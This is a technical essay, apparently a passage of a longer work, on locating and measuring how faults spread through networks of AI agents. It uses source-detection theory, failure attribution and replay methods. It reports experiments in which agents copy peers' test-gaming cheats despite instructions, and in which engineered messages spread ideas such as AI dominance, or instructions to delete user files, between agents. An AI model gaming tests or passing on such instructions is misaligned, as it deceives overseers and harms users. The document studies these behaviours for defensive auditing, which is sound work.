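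Even the most probable candidate is often wrong. On a line, the chance of naming the true source falls to zero as the rumour spreads. Shah and Zaman prove that it approaches 1/4 on a regular tree where every node has three neighbours, and that on regular trees with more neighbours it is above zero but at most 1/2 in the long run. On some trees that grow more slowly, the chance can approach 1. *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees* (2011) extends the analysis to irregular random trees and to other distributions of delays. For networks with loops, Shah and Zaman assume that the rumour took the shortest paths. In simulations on maps of the internet and the US power grid, their estimate was the source or a node within a few hops of it.

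Observing several separate rumours from one source can considerably raise the probability of detecting that source, according to the survey *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* (2025). An agent that keeps producing the same fault should therefore be easier to find than one that produces it only once.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful for AI systems. Agents differ in how often they originate a fault, but the observer can easily allow for this by multiplying R(v) by q(v). If node 2 in the example is a tenth as likely as the others to originate the rumour, its score drops to 1.2 and node 1 leads with 8. Edges in Shah and Zaman's model also run both ways, but when an agent reads a document without changing it, the direction is known, which can be enough to identify the source. If the edges in the example ran only from 1 to 2 and 3, and from 2 to 4 and 5, only node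 1 could have reached all the others. Dates are even more useful than directions. Eriksen used the recorded history of the repositories to find the origin of the react-codeshift command, without a probability model.

The observer also has to see every affected node. An auditor who can run only a few tests must choose which nodes to test, and the best choice again depends on the objective. *Information Theoretic Optimal Surveillance for Epidemic Prevalence in Networks* (Mishra, Adiga and colleagues, 2026) studies which nodes give the most information about the size of an outbreak under the independent cascade model. In a long chain with the source at one end and a transmission probability of 0.9, the best node for detecting that the behaviour has spread at all is the source's neighbour, which is active 90% of the time. The best node for estimating the size of the outbreak, according to the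 paper's formula, is about seven steps from the source, where the probability of activation is close to 50% and the test result is therefore most informative.

### Sampling backwards from observed failures

Reverse reachable sets give another way to look for sources, and it allows for more than one. Ordinarily the backward searches start from random nodes of the whole graph. An auditor can start them only from the nodes that have failed. Call this set F, and let R be a reverse reachable set whose target is a random member of F. Then

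the expected number of nodes in F that S reaches = |F| × P(R contains at least one node of S),

where |F| is the number of failed nodes. The proof is the same as for the whole graph. Choosing seeds now means covering the observed failures with as few candidates as possible, and because this is still a coverage function, greedy selection keeps its 1 − 1/e guarantee.

The weakness is that the method now ignores healthy nodes. Suppose five agents fail. All five read document d, which has no other readers and transmits the fault to each reader with probability 0.5. They also read document h, which has 100 readers and would transmit the fault to each with probability 0.9. Greedy selection picks h because it reaches 4.5 of the five failures on average, against 2.5 for d. But if h had been the source, about 90 agents should have failed. The probability that exactly these five fail is about 3% (0.5⁵)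 if d is the source, and about 6 in 10⁹⁶ (0.9⁵ × 0.1⁹⁵) if h is.

The auditor can easily drop every candidate that doesn't show the behaviour itself, and stop each backward search at a healthy node, since nothing passed through it. For the remaining candidates, the auditor should compare how many failures each one predicts with how many occurred. These steps don't solve the problem with x and y, which cover the same ten failures, so greedy selection returns only one of them. Listing each candidate's individual coverage next to its marginal gain would show that y covers them too.

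### Where to place correctors

An auditor may prefer to add to the network rather than remove from it. In *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, Itkin (2026) asks where to put a few strong, expensive models among many cheap, unreliable ones so that the whole group ends up near the truth.

The model isn't a cascade. Each agent holds a number and keeps moving towards the average of its neighbours' numbers, while a common anchor of strength κ holds the group in place. Some unknown agents have a bias. A corrector at node i pulls that node towards the truth with strength w_i. The errors at which the group settles are M⁻¹g, where g lists the biases and

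M = L + κI + W.

L is the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every edge. I is the identity matrix, and W has the correctors' strengths on its diagonal. Itkin measures the group's overall error as H, the sum of the diagonal entries of M⁻¹, and looks for the correctors that reduce H most within a budget.

For two connected agents with κ = 1 and correctors of strength 1, H is 4/3 without a corrector. One corrector lowers H by 1/3, to 1, and a second lowers it by 1/4, to 3/4, so the returns diminish.

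Itkin proves that this holds on every connected graph, even if the correctors differ in strength. As corrector i gets stronger, H falls at a rate equal to the sum of the squared entries in column i of M⁻¹. These entries are never negative, because a bias in one agent pulls all the others in the same direction. Adding any other corrector makes every entry smaller or leaves it unchanged. Adding other correctors therefore never increases the amount by which corrector i reduces H, so the reduction in H is submodular.

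Removing x and y had the opposite property, because a single remaining source was enough to activate all ten readers in the cascade. In the averaging model, one corrector always helps a little, whatever the others do. To rely on the guarantee for corrections, an auditor therefore has to know how agents combine their inputs as well as where those inputs come from.

Itkin's greedy rule picks the node that reduces H the most per unit of budget. With an extra search over small starting sets, it achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible reduction. In simulations on a random graph, it reached a lower error than placement by degree or at random with the same budget. The simulations used the averaging model that Itkin designed the rule for, so they don't show how real agents would respond.

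Itkin did test real agents, but compared high-degree nodes with random ones. In a network of 25 agents, six always voted for the false answer. The agents that were free to change their votes ran on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the question had no content, so they could rely only on their neighbours' votes. The true answer won half the time with about 1.7 correctors when they were placed on the nodes with the most neighbours, and with about 7 when they were placed at random. When the correctors were themselves models that reasoned from evidence and were right about 89% of the time, these numbers rose to 3.8 and 10.

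The advantage disappeared as the voting agents received evidence of their own. With full evidence, they corrected themselves regardless of where the correctors were. Position in the graph is therefore useful mainly when agents copy one another. Timing also matters in Itkin's majority-vote model. On a sparse random graph where every agent has five neighbours and opinions start evenly split, the truth wins if correctors slightly outnumber false seeds. If everyone already holds the falsehood, overturning it takes correctors at about 28% of the nodes, even with hardly any false seeds.

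### Finding the decisive step in one failed run

Much recent research is about finding the source within a single run of a team of agents, where the nodes are the agents' steps. The usual target is the decisive error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define it as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, allowing everything after that step to change. This definition combines two of the questions above, because the decisive error is the earliest of the steps worth correcting.

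The standard benchmark for tracing a failure to its source is Who&When, from 2025, in which experts read failed runs and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), it draws on 127 systems, and the best automated methods at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. By October 2026, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had reached 72.3% for agents and 52.7% for steps. In November, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) beat the most accurate of ten other methods by 2 to 3 percentage points on steps while using at least 66% fewer tokens, but DeFA wasn't among the ten.

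The right step is harder to identify in longer runs. The benchmark has 126 runs averaging 8.7 steps and 58 averaging 51.6 steps. Liao and colleagues name the right step in 50.0% of the shorter runs and 32.8% of the longer ones, but they name the right agent more often in the longer runs (74.1%, against 66.7% in the shorter ones).

The source is hard to find partly because it may look less suspicious than what follows from it. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". In one of their examples, an agent clicks on the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. It then makes many failed attempts to recover, so a method that scores each step separately tends to pick one of those as the source of the failure.

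Knowing who read what isn't enough to find the actual source. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces that lie farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error goes into the final answer. Tracing the answer back along the edges leads to the program, which made no mistake. When Guo and colleagues gave their model only a graph of which steps depended on which, the results were mixed. Adding a check of whether each step had used its sources correctly raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs tested.

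Accuracy is much higher when researchers plant the error. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by injecting one error into a successful run and kept only if it then failed. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues name the right step 80.3% of the time. But planted errors seem far easier to spot. When the same model is only asked to read the whole run and name the step, it is right 69.7% of the time on these runs, against 17.9% on the original benchmark.

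### Re-running with one step changed

Most of these methods never test their answer. Liao and colleagues, for instance, have a language model judge whether correcting a step would have saved the run, following how the experts labelled the benchmark. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) objects that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. The paper proposes that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should restore the agent's state at that point, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue.

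Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turned re-running into a scoring rule. Small models worked as agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, and 62 of their failed runs became test items. A second model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action:

1. The software restores the shop to its exact state before that step.
2. The new action replaces the old one, and the original agent continues alone. This happens five times.
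3. As a placebo, the software also replays the agent's original action five times from the same state.
4. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the placebo.

The placebo matters because an agent may succeed on a second try by chance. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, although the differences among the models were too small to rank them reliably. Canale and Soulis also cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always blaming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing labelled benchmarks, but hardly better than chance on failures where a replay can confirm the decisive step. In Canale and Soulis's own test, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its result by 17.1 points.

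A good score means that the model found a step where an intervention works, which may not be the step where the failure began. Preventing a failure during a run is also a different task from explaining it afterwards. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the best models at explaining finished runs but the weakest of five at intervening during a run.

A replay can show whether a particular message made a difference in a particular run, which no calculation on a graph can do. σ is an average over possible runs, and it takes the transmission probabilities as given. If an agent fails just as often after the auditor corrects the message it read, that message didn't cause the failure, even if the graph has a strong edge there. Enough of these replays would also measure an edge's transmission probability directly.

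Replays need careful interpretation because agents behave partly at random. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) resamples one step at a time from the same model and reruns everything after it. But resampling an early, irrelevant step also resamples the later step that mattered, so the early step appears to have an effect. Shah therefore blames the latest step where resampling still measurably changes the outcome.

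Changing one step at a time also has the same weakness as removing one document. If x and y are both bad, replays without either one still fail, so neither appears responsible. Shah uses Shapley values for failures that depend on several steps. The Shapley value of a cause is its average contribution over all the orders in which the causes could be added. Document x contributes ten agents if it comes before y and none if it comes after, so its average is five, as is y's. Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known answers, where it assigned almost equal blame to two steps that caused a failure only together.

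Restoring a state exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference. For real software tasks, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 80 of 111 runs replayed exactly.

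Replay also takes a lot of computation. The failed runs of Canale and Soulis average 66 steps, so trying a single replacement at every step, with five continuations and five placebos each, would take an average of 660 continuations per run. A graph can reduce the number of checks. Guo and colleagues used their dependency graph to choose which transfers of information to check. On three sets of runs, this matched or beat checking every transfer, with 13% to 23% as many checks.

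## How far harmful behaviour passes between AI agents

The argument's first premise is that behaviour passes along edges. An experimenter can test this by controlling what each agent sees. Seeing two connected agents fail one after the other is not enough, because they may share a model, a task or a set of instructions. Several groups ran controlled tests in 2026 and found that bad behaviour passes between agents, sometimes almost every time, but that some receiving models hardly ever adopt it.

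### A cheat in the shared record

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models, and wrote down the design, sample size and analysis of each experiment before running it. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Every agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as written. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for instance with code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer it expected.

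Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so cheats were labelled "accepted" and correct solutions "rejected".

In live teams of 4 and 16, 94% of agents with an accepted cheat in view cheated, against 4% of those with only honest work in view. Exposure wasn't random in these teams, because the record contained whatever the teammates had written. If agents are more likely to cheat on one problem than another, teams working on that problem will have more cheats in the record and more cheats afterwards. Vaid dealt with this in later experiments by planting the record, using a real cheater's code and changing one feature at a time. Across ten comparisons with 1,779 agents in these experiments, the odds of cheating were 119 times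 higher with an accepted cheat in view than for agents working alone or with an empty record.

Cheating rose in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

How often agents copied a cheat varied with its recorded outcome and who wrote it. When the record also showed that auditors had overturned the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents copying it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied those written by the experimenter in only 11 of 84.

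The spread of cheating also depended on the channel. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated again, against 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over and could read only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Notes were therefore a much weaker edge than code, even though both connected the same kind of agents.

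### One planted cheater among 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating by a single agent could spread further. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In every network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others always submitted honest code. The remaining 191 agents were free to choose whether to cheat.

When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. It reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, and agents with none cheated in 2%.

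The planted cheat can't have caused all of the cheating, even though the pattern looks like a cascade. In the first round, about 21 agents per network cheated (11% of 191), but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 of the 21 must have cheated without seeing a cheat. The comparison of 44% with 2% also isn't randomised. A problem that makes cheating more likely affects both an agent and its neighbours, even if they don't influence each other, so part of the gap may come from the problem.

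Vaid used two problems, and the cheat spread on only the first. All 3,055 agents that worked on the second followed the rule. Each agent worked on only one problem, so these agents hadn't cheated on the first and then stopped. An auditor who had measured the edges on one problem would have been badly wrong about the other.

Cheating reached 26% of agents in the clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, and 34% in the random networks, where they seldom were. The live-edge model would predict a difference in this direction, because several cheaters in a clustered network reach the same few agents, but the experiment had too few networks to confirm the difference.

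### Hearing about a cheat from a peer

Ozer and colleagues found a much smaller effect on a similar task. They ran 420 teams, each with three agents on the same model and a fourth, scripted teammate. After every agent had run its tests once, the teammate was randomly assigned to post that it had cheated, post that it had reported the problem honestly, or post nothing. The three agents had different problems, so they couldn't copy one another's code.

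Agents cheated in 66.2% of cases after the confession, 62.9% with a silent teammate and 55.7% after the honest message. The confession rate is only 3.3 percentage points above the silent-teammate rate, although the odds ratio from the statistical analysis is 1.96. These figures can both be right because a teammate can't change the behaviour of a model that always or never cheats. In the group's earlier work with the same seven models, two never cheated and one cheated every time. Averaging over all seven therefore hides larger effects in the models that sometimes cheat.

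Several differences from Vaid's experiments could explain the smaller effect. The scripted teammate only described its cheat, whereas Vaid's agents could read working code for their own problem. Ozer and colleagues also told their agents that three earlier attempts had failed, and well over half of the agents cheated with no encouragement from a peer.

### Fourteen receiving models

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest comparison of receivers. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check without doing the task properly. The researchers trained two small open models, the senders, until they regularly tricked the software that tested their code. Each sender relied mainly on its own trick. The receivers were 14 models without that training. Each saw a few of a sender's passing submissions for other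 tasks, then wrote code for its own.

Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check that the tricks couldn't get around. The results below cover only receivers that saw three submissions or a single written plan.

| Receiving model | Hacks after code from the Qwen sender | Hacks after code from the Gemma sender | Hacks after a plan from the Qwen sender |
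| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 21.4% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 18.0% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 8.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.6% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |

The receiving model clearly matters most in the first column, but a single rate can't describe how susceptible a receiver is. Gemini 3.5 Flash copied one sender's trick in two thirds of cases and the other's almost never. Llama 3.3 70B never picked up a hack from code, yet it was the most likely of these models to carry out a plan that contained one. Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate can mean a model couldn't recognise or reproduce the trick, not that it refused to use it.

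A low rate on the first attempt can also understate how often the behaviour spreads. When a receiver's code failed, the researchers returned the error report and let it try again with the sender's code still in view. With these retries, GPT-5.5 produced a hack in 14.5% of the episodes that began with a failure, compared with a rate of 0.8% on first attempts. Since the independent cascade model allows only one attempt per edge, the transmission probability for agents that work in a loop should cover the whole collaboration, not just the first reply.

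### Ideas that agents pass on

In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described an "AI worm", a prompt that copied itself between AI-powered applications. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied a process closer to persuasion, in which an agent adopts an idea and then chooses to pass it on in ordinary messages.

The first setting was a team of six coding agents. One agent started with an idea and could only send messages. The others had programming tasks, and the researchers counted them as infected only if their own memory files clearly advocated the idea at the end. Two of the ideas were harmless, such as a passion for whale conservation, and two were harmful, such as AI dominance over humans. The harmless ideas spread more readily. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on GPT-5.4,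 Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

Adoption was much lower when the first agent could reach only one teammate, who could then reach the rest. The independent cascade model predicts some drop. If every edge has probability 0.5, an agent that can message all five others directly infects 2.5 of them on average. If it has to go through one of them, the average is 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.5, not counting messages among the others. But Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the drop to messages often failing on the second step, so a rate measured on the first step would have been too high for the second.

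In the second setting, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages for a few turns and then kept only their files. Each newly infected agent went on to meet others. The researchers measured how often agents passed on four instructions, which ranged from leaving an advertisement in a file to deleting a user's files.

| Sender | Meetings in which the sender didn't try | Meetings in which the receiver didn't take it up | Meetings that infected the receiver |
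| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first agent | 1% | 38% | 61% |
| A later agent with the idea in its standing instructions | 23% | 22% | 55% |
| A later agent with the idea only in an ordinary file | 68% | 14% | 17% |

Of the infected agents, 88% had stored the idea in their standing instructions, which load at the start of every session. The last column is the transmission probability, and the other two show why it varies. When senders tried to pass on the idea, receivers accepted it in more than half of the meetings in all three rows. The biggest difference was whether the sender still acted on the idea after losing its memory of the earlier conversation. A model of spread based only on the receiver would not capture this difference.

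The receiving models also differed in susceptibility. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro very resistant, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents running on Haiku passed on harmful actions but no harmful ideology. A short warning in the receiver's instructions stopped nearly all spread. The researchers had also selected the messages over many trials for how well they spread, so the rates in the table are for a well-prepared attack. An ordinary fault that nobody designed to spread could have much lower rates.

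### When spread keeps growing

According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, if an infected agent infects each agent it meets with probability p, the infection tends to grow when agents meet more than 1/p others. An infected agent with m contacts infects m × p of them on average, and the number of infected agents grows if this product is above 1. Growth therefore requires at least two contacts per agent at p = 0.55 and six at p = 0.17.

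The rule describes averages, so an infection above the threshold can still die out. Suppose p is 0.5 and every infected agent meets three new agents. Each then infects 1.5 others on average. Let q be the probability that the whole infection eventually dies out. Each of the three contacts either escapes infection, with probability 0.5, or becomes infected and starts a branch that dies out, with probability 0.5q. All three must end in one of these ways, so

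q = (0.5 + 0.5q)³.

The smallest positive solution is √5 − 2, or about 0.24. Almost a quarter of such infections disappear by chance, so a few runs where this happens don't show that a network is safe.

Hu and colleagues derive a different threshold for agents that learn from a pool of earlier work. Let x be the fraction of hacks among the passing submissions in the pool. Each agent sees k of them at random:

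1. If x is small, the chance that exactly one of the k is a hack is about kx, and the chance of seeing more than one is negligible.
2. An agent that sees one hack produces a hack itself with probability θ. Each attempt therefore adds about kxθ hacks to the next pool.
3. Only passing submissions enter the pool. Almost all agents see no hack, and they pass with probability u.
4. The new fraction of hacks is therefore about (kθ/u) × x, which is larger than x if kθ/u is above 1.

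With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the factor is 0.625 on easy tasks where u is 0.8, so hacks die out. If u is 0.25, the factor is 2 and hacks multiply, even though agents are no more willing to cheat. This agrees with the experiments, in which honest solutions that passed generally diluted the hacks over the full set of tasks, but several chains of agents kept hacking on hard tasks after the original sender had left. In a shared pool, an honest neighbour's work takes up places that a hack might have filled, an effect that the independent cascade model leaves out.

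### The causal effect of one hostile agent

Most of these experiments measure single steps. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured the total effect of one agent. They simulated each online discussion twice, with the same opening post, network, order of turns and random seed. The only difference was that they instructed the first agent to reply with hostility in one run and constructively in the other. A classifier scored every later message by the other agents for toxicity, from 0 to 1. The difference in scores between the two runs is the first agent's effect.

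With 200 pairs for each network shape, a hostile first agent raised the average toxicity of the others by 0.268 in a chain, 0.107 in a branching tree and 0.025 in a wide, shallow tree. Expected spread counts total activity, so the average increase has to be multiplied by the number of later messages. This gives about 0.8 for the chain, which had three later messages, and 4.2 for the branching tree, which had 39, so the branching tree ranks above the chain. The size of this gap is uncertain because the branching tree's average has a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.220.

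Wang and colleagues also gave agents a running summary of the discussion and the latest message instead of the full transcript. Every summary scored below 0.5, the classifier's usual cut-off for toxic text, but the replies had an average toxicity of 0.141 when the first agent was hostile and 0.001 when it was constructive. The latest message explains some of this gap. When agents saw only the summary, the gap was between 0.012 and 0.097, depending on the averaging method.

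Removing toxic messages before the software wrote the summary almost eliminated the gap, while rewriting summaries that scored as toxic left most of it in place. So a node can pass on a behaviour that it doesn't show. The backward searches described earlier stop at healthy nodes, on the assumption that nothing passed through them, so they would stop at the clean-looking summary and never reach the hostile agent behind it.

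### Agents in open use

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides the largest public record of agents reading one another's output. Researchers can get plenty of data from it, but they cannot control which agents see which posts.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that later conflict was more likely in threads with early hostility, which it calls contagion. But a provocative opening post could cause both without any agent influencing another. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same opening post in both runs of a pair, which isn't possible with existing threads.

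Shared instructions can make behaviour look even more as if it is spreading between agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook's agents fetch a file from the platform every 30 minutes and follow the instructions in it. The paper uses archived copies to date six changes to these instructions, and traces three large shifts in activity to such changes, including a surge to 148,897 posts in a day and a later halving of daily posts. Thousands of agents changed their behaviour at about the same time because they had all read the same file.

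Many of the possible edges may also carry very little influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads and that in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. It is unclear which nodes are agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites an analysis of about 47,000 posts from the first three days, which found no reliable way to distinguish human from AI authorship.

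Observation can still provide evidence against spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million Moltbook posts for messages that asked agents to pass them on, and found about 2,000 by some 400 authors. In the most prominent of several groups of similar posts that at first looked like successful cascades, seven accounts posting at regular intervals had written most of the posts. A few other agents followed the request, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did. If the request had been passing from agent to agent, it should have continued for a while without those accounts. The one partial exception, a mock religion, lasted a little longer, but it was popular among humans, who may have told their agents about it.

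The researchers then built a local copy of such a network and tried to spread instructions through posts instead of direct messages. Their usual methods failed because agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and because unrelated posts diluted the instructions. The rates from one-to-one meetings would therefore greatly overstate spread on a platform like Moltbook.

### Which rates could serve as transmission probabilities

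A transmission probability should count only the activations that a contact causes. The share of agents that cheat after a contact is usually higher, because some would have cheated anyway. Let r₀ be the share that activates without the contact and r₁ the share with it. If the contact acts independently of everything else, an agent stays inactive only if it doesn't activate by itself and the contact fails, so 1 − r₁ = (1 − r₀)(1 − p). Hence

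p = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀).

The experiments that randomised a single contact, or planted one, give these values.

| Receiving model and contact | r₀ | r₁ | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.6-luna, one accepted cheat (Vaid) | 44% | 96% | 93% |
| gpt-4.1, one accepted cheat (Vaid) | 9% | 86% | 85% |
| gpt-5.6-terra, one accepted cheat (Vaid) | 17% | 58% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, an accepted cheat (Vaid) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
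| Seven models together, a peer's confession (Ozer and colleagues) | 62.9% | 66.2% | 9% |

The zero for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from 84 cases, so the true probability could still be as high as about 3.5%. The rates from Hu and colleagues and from Papadopoulos and colleagues need almost no correction, because agents would hardly ever have activated without the contact. The 44% from Vaid's large networks can't be used, because it doesn't come from a randomised comparison and some agents had several cheating neighbours. Wang and colleagues report differences in a score, and converting these to probabilities would require counting how many messages crossed a chosen cut-off in each run.

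How often a harmful behaviour passes between agents depends heavily on the receiving model, but a ranking of models from one experiment may not hold in another. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5. In Vaid's tests, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, while every OpenAI model did. An auditor would have to measure p for the models, tasks and channels in their own network, and again after a model update.

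Even rough values can change the result substantially. In the earlier chain from A to B to C, with A active and Vaid's figures used for both edges, the expected spread is about 2.8 if B and C both run on gpt-5.6-luna and 1.7 if they both run on gpt-5.6-terra. If B runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and C on gpt-5.6-luna, it is 1, because B never picks up the cheat. Swapping those two models raises it to 1.93.

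## How repeated exposure adds up

Most of the transmission probabilities measured so far describe a single contact, but an agent in a real network may meet the same behaviour many times. The second premise is that these exposures act independently. If each one succeeds with probability p, then m of them activate a node with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m.

Each exposure therefore adds less than the one before it.

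Real agents may depart from this formula in either direction. Seeing a second copy of a cheat might barely raise an agent's chance of adopting it, or an agent might ignore one colleague who cheats but follow three. The direction matters because greedy selection can still work when exposures aren't independent, as long as each one adds less than the one before.

### Diminishing returns without independence

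*Influential Nodes in a Diffusion Model for Social Networks* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2005) describes the decreasing cascade model, in which the chance that an attempt succeeds can depend on which contacts have already failed. Here p_v(u, S) is the probability that u activates v after all the contacts in S have tried and failed. The model requires that the order in which a group of contacts tries does not change the overall chance that v activates, and that p_v(u, S) never rises as S grows. In the independent cascade model, p_v(u, S) stays constant.

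Kempe and colleagues prove that σ is submodular under these conditions, so greedy selection keeps its 1 − 1/e guarantee. They let the cascade from the first seeds finish before activating a new seed, w. After a larger first cascade, fewer inactive nodes remain, and each attempt to activate one is no more likely to succeed than after a smaller cascade. On average, w therefore adds no more to a larger seed set than to a smaller one it contains.

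They needed this new proof because independent coin flips, or any other way of drawing live edges at random, can't reproduce every decreasing cascade. In their example, a node has four contacts. The first two to try each succeed with probability 0.5, and all later attempts fail. An agent that reads only the first two messages on a subject would behave like this. Suppose that some random set of live edges gave the same probabilities:

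1. With all four contacts active, the node stays inactive with probability 0.25. This must be the probability that no edge is live.
2. Any two contacts activate the node with probability 0.75, the same as all four. So the live edges can never come only from the other two, and whenever any edge is live, at least three are.
3. A single contact activates the node with probability 0.5, so its edge is live half the time. Some edge is live 75% of the time, so in the other 25% the live edges are exactly those from the other three contacts.
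4. This is true of each of the four contacts, which gives four separate cases of 25% each. Together with the 25% from line 1, the probabilities add up to 125%, which is impossible.

The decreasing cascade condition is stricter than the guarantee for greedy selection requires, because the linear threshold model violates the condition and still has the guarantee. Suppose a node in this model has three contacts, each with weight 1/3. The first contact succeeds with probability 1/3. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 1/2, and if that fails too, the third is certain to succeed, so the chance of success rises with every failure.

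A more general condition covers both cases. A node's response function f gives the probability that it activates, depending on which of its contacts are active. *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks* (Mossel and Roch, 2009) proves that σ is submodular if every node's response function is zero without active contacts, never falls when an active contact is added, and is itself submodular. Different nodes can have different response functions. In the last example, each active contact raises f by 1/3, so later contacts never add more than earlier ones and the condition holds.

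The proof compares cascades from two seed sets, A and B, with cascades from their union and their intersection. It coordinates the random draws so that every node activated from the union is also activated from A or from B. Using the same random threshold for a node in every cascade doesn't guarantee this. Suppose contact a comes from A, contact b comes from B, and f is 0.4 with either of them and 0.8 with both. A node with a threshold of 0.6 then activates from the union but from neither set alone. Mossel and Roch instead let a activate the node when the threshold is in the lowest 40% of its range, and b when it is in the highest 40%. Each contact alone still activates the node with probability 0.4, but the probability that one or the other does is 0.8, which matches the union. This always works if returns diminish, because f for both contacts is then never more than the sum of f for each.

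### Two sources that only work together

The guarantee can fail completely if returns grow. Suppose the auditor can pick two nodes. Documents u1 and u2 together activate 100 agents, but neither activates any alone. Document v activates two agents and document w activates one, and these three groups of agents do not overlap.

| Candidate | Marginal gain as first seed | Marginal gain after v |
| --- | --- | --- |
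| u1 | 1 | 1 |
| u2 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 3 | already chosen |
| w | 2 | 2 |

Greedy selection picks v and w, for a spread of 5. The best pair is u1 and u2, with a spread of 102. Document u2 adds 1 to the empty set but 101 to {u1}, so its marginal gain grows, which violates submodularity. With a million agents in place of the 100, greedy selection would still get a spread of 5, so it can't guarantee any fixed percentage of the optimum. A third pick wouldn't necessarily help, since u1 and u2 would then tie with each of the agents they activate together.

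A better algorithm can't solve the problem in general. In *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization*, Schoenebeck and Tao (2017) study response functions where the second active contact adds more than the first and later ones add less and less. They prove that guaranteeing any fixed percentage of the best spread is NP-hard for any such function, even one that is barely non-submodular. They chose this shape because studies of online communities, viral marketing and Twitter had found that the second contact had more influence on average than the first.

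The best placement of seeds also changes when a behaviour needs repeated exposure to spread. *Think Globally, Act Locally* (Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu, 2020) studies nodes that activate only when at least r of their neighbours are active, where r is 2 or more. It proves that, on large random networks made up of communities and with connections that aren't extremely sparse, the best strategy puts all the seeds in one community. Under the independent cascade model, a second seed in the same community often adds little, so greedy selection tends to spread seeds out. An auditor who used greedy selection under that model for a behaviour that needs reinforcement could therefore inspect one source in each of five groups and miss the single group whose sources act together.

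### Agents that count endorsements

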